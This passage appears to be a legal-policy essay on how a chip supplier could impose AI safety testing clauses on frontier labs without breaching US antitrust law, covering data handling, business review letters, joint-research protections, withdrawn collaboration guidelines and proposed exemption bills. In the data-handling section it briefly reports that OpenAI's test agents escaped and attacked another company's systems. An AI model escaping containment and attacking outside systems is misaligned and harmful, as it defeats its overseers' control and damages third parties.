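> This condition takes effect when Customer signs, whatever any other customer does. Before releasing a model trained with more than the published amount of computing power, Customer must have an independent tester check whether the model gives substantial help in making biological weapons. Customer may choose any tester that meets the published criteria, may propose an equally effective test, and may release the model once it passes. Supplier will use Customer's confidential data only to enforce this agreement and to detect security threats. It will not tell other customers whether Customer has signed or complied. It may warn them of a technical threat without revealing Customer's identity or plans. This condition ends after two years unless both parties renew it.

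The first draft makes each lab's obligation depend on its rivals' signatures. It also has the chipmaker pass messages between the labs and sets a common release date for them. The redraft drops the common date because the hazard depends on what a model can do, and delaying a model that has passed its safety tests doesn't make it safer.

Under the second version, a customer can negotiate how to test but not whether to test. That limits how far a customer as large as OpenAI could weaken the clause. A lab could still propose a test it knows it will pass, so the chipmaker needs staff or advisers who can tell whether the proposed test is as good as the one it would replace.

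Redrafting the terms cannot change how the labs came to sign them. If the five labs had agreed on the safer wording in a meeting and then sent it to the chipmaker, the sentence about "whatever any other customer does" would be untrue.

### Handling data and breaches

ICLE, the research centre that supported the hotels in the Atlantic City case, recommends a model for handling data: the proposed settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. As ICLE describes the settlement, the software can base a landlord's recommendation on that landlord's own confidential data and on public data, but not on competitors' confidential data. A chipmaker could likewise judge a lab's compliance using only that lab's usage records and public information. It should keep those records from its sales and investment staff, and a cloud provider should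 keep them from its own model developers.

Keeping customers' data completely separate could be dangerous, because a supplier that serves several labs might be the first to notice an attack like the one in July, when OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked another company's systems. A safer clause lets the supplier's security team compare data across customers. The team can then tell other customers which addresses to block or which flaw to repair, without revealing that the affected lab was in the middle of a large training run.

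When one lab complains about another, the chipmaker should investigate without telling the complainant the result, and should choose any penalty itself, preferably from a published scale. A lab that never hears the result may stop sending reports. If the clause covered hundreds of customers, the chipmaker could reassure complainants by publishing yearly totals of breaches and penalties, but with only five labs, each could probably work out from the totals who was responsible.

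### Hazards that depend on what rivals do

These precautions have little downside when a lab benefits from a safeguard whatever its rivals do. The downside is greater with a lab like the earlier Lab D, which would accept testing only if it expected at least two rivals to accept. The chipmaker can still promise publicly to refuse chips to any lab that crosses the threshold without signing. Lab D can then rely on that policy, much as Coca-Cola's distributors could. But the promise does not cover rivals that buy their chips elsewhere.

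The precautions would probably make a cap on training unworkable, because a lab like Lab B in the earlier example would accept a cap only if it knew that its rivals were bound too. Better drafting cannot solve this problem, so the supplier would need official clearance or, preferably, a law.

### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge conduct that a company proposes. To request one, the company describes its plan in full and supplies the relevant documents. The department can ask for more information and make its own inquiries. It may then state its current intentions or decline to take a position, and it publishes the request and its answer. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

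The department considers only proposed conduct, so a chipmaker has to ask before its clause takes effect. The answer covers only the companies that requested it, and the department can change its mind later. The answer also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

Just Security points out that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. A supplier planning a standard clause can more easily wait, and it has a settled text to submit, whereas labs responding jointly to an emergency may have nothing in writing. If the labs want protection too, they should be careful about requesting it jointly, because the competitors would have to discuss the clause with each other to prepare the request.

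In a July 2020 letter, the department concluded that Avanci's proposed platform for licensing many companies' 5G patents as a package was unlikely to harm competition. ICLE notes that one important safeguard was the patent owners' freedom to license their patents separately. A chipmaker could try to persuade the department by pointing to its labs' freedom to negotiate and to buy chips elsewhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because a carmaker needs many different 5G patents at once, while AI labs sell rival products.

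### Joint research and cyber threats

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, protects some joint ventures. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can award actual damages but not treble damages. To qualify for the damages limit, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC, normally within 90 days of signing their agreement.

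A chipmaker and several labs could probably use the Act to develop a test for biological risks. The Act is unlikely to protect a supply clause that requires the labs to take the test, because selling chips on conditions is not joint research or production. It also excludes agreements that restrict output and most restrictions on products that participants develop outside the venture, such as a lab's own models. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial for agreements on the pace of AI development.

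The companies can therefore develop and publish the test together, but the chipmaker should decide afterwards, without them, whether to require it.

A supplier can rely on an April 2014 policy statement when it shares warnings about attacks. In that statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which reveal little about prices or business plans. A warning about a malicious program on a cloud provider's servers fits this description well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that the statement does not adequately cover newer problems, such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Nothing in the statement suggests that a supplier could tell one lab when another plans to train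 its next model.

Congress gave this kind of sharing firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and the House had voted to extend it to 2035.

### Waiting for new guidelines

Companies have had no general federal guidelines on working with competitors since 11 December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines, which they called out of date. The agencies left the 2014 statement in force, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. In March, the department's acting antitrust chief promised clearer rules, as Eichelberger (2026) reported in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*. The agencies were still revising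 the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had not published a replacement by early December. The department issued a memo on AI on 3 December, but it concerned companies' own use of the technology, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

ICLE wants the agencies to restore the old guidelines' safety zone for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of any affected market. That would hardly help a supplier as large as Nvidia or a group of leading labs, and the zone never covered agreements that were unlawful per se. ICLE also asks the agencies to keep a platform's own policies distinct from agreements among competitors, which would be more useful. A supplier would benefit from an official statement that competitors do not conspire merely by accepting the same published safety terms.

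Senior officials have shown little interest in going beyond guidance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established AI companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. He is not against guidance, however, and as a commissioner in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the guidelines.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked. He also said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by early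 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Their predecessors also oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already cover dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's antitrust post at the time, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Khan and Kanter were in charge when the agencies withdrew the guidelines that had helped companies recognise legitimate cooperation.

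Those who want a safe harbour, including Felstead and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, worry that uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. The officials' reassurances only partly address this concern, because Woodward can decide whether his department sues but cannot stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. The antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November gave good reasons to prefer guidance to an exemption. One is that agencies can correct a mistake in guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

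### Would an exemption for labs protect their supplier?

Only a law can remove the risk of private lawsuits, but politicians and labs have mostly discussed exemptions for AI developers. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei asked for a waiver covering competing frontier labs. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office also presents the July bill as a defence for "AI developers".

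The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect any "2 or more non-Federal entities" and counts hardware as assistance they can give each other. A chipmaker could therefore claim the exemption, but qualifying would be harder for it than for the labs.

Each company would have to prove that any purpose of its actions other than reducing the listed risks was insubstantial. A chipmaker may also want to avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation. It should record those reasons to show that it decided alone, but the records could then cause it to lose the exemption.

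A chipmaker could also unknowingly miss the requirement to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay or limit. If it believes it has five separate contracts, it will not report an agreement among the labs. If a court infers such an agreement two years later, it will be too late to give notice. The chipmaker could report its own contracts as a precaution, but it is unclear whether that notice would cover an agreement that nobody had mentioned.

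The bill may protect too much in one respect. It expressly excludes price-fixing and boycotts only from the part on sharing information and assistance, not from the part on coordinated delays and limits. A price agreement would rarely count as a limit on developing AI, but labs that persuaded a chipmaker to cut off a rival could say they were limiting that rival's training. If they proved a genuine safety purpose, the department could stop them only by showing that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall, not by showing harm to competition.

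Congress could deal with all three problems by adding something like this:

> A supplier may claim this exemption for a safety condition in its own contracts if it gave notice before the condition took effect. The notice also covers any agreement among the supplier's customers to accept that condition, but no other agreement among them. For the supplier, earning ordinary sales revenue and avoiding liability are not disqualifying purposes. This exemption does not cover any agreement on prices, customers or markets, any exchange of price or cost information, or any agreement among competitors, whether made directly or through a supplier, to deny supplies to another firm.

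The supplier could still decide on its own to refuse a lab that rejected the condition, because *Colgate* allows that. Labs could not agree to demand the refusal, even if they sincerely thought the other lab was dangerous. They would have to take their evidence to the government. That could take valuable time, but it is better than letting companies decide together which of their competitors can buy chips.

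Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### Terms that the government requires

If a law makes every chipmaker impose the same condition, the law explains why the contracts are identical, and the labs have no decision to coordinate on. Chip location checks may soon be an example. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the defence bill. A supplier that adds its own testing clause to the required checks would still have to justify that clause.

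Official encouragement gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The same caution applies to the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nvidia signed it alongside competing labs, and the companies agreed to meet about safety standards. If Nvidia introduced a testing clause soon after such a meeting, it would need records showing that it made the decision on its own.
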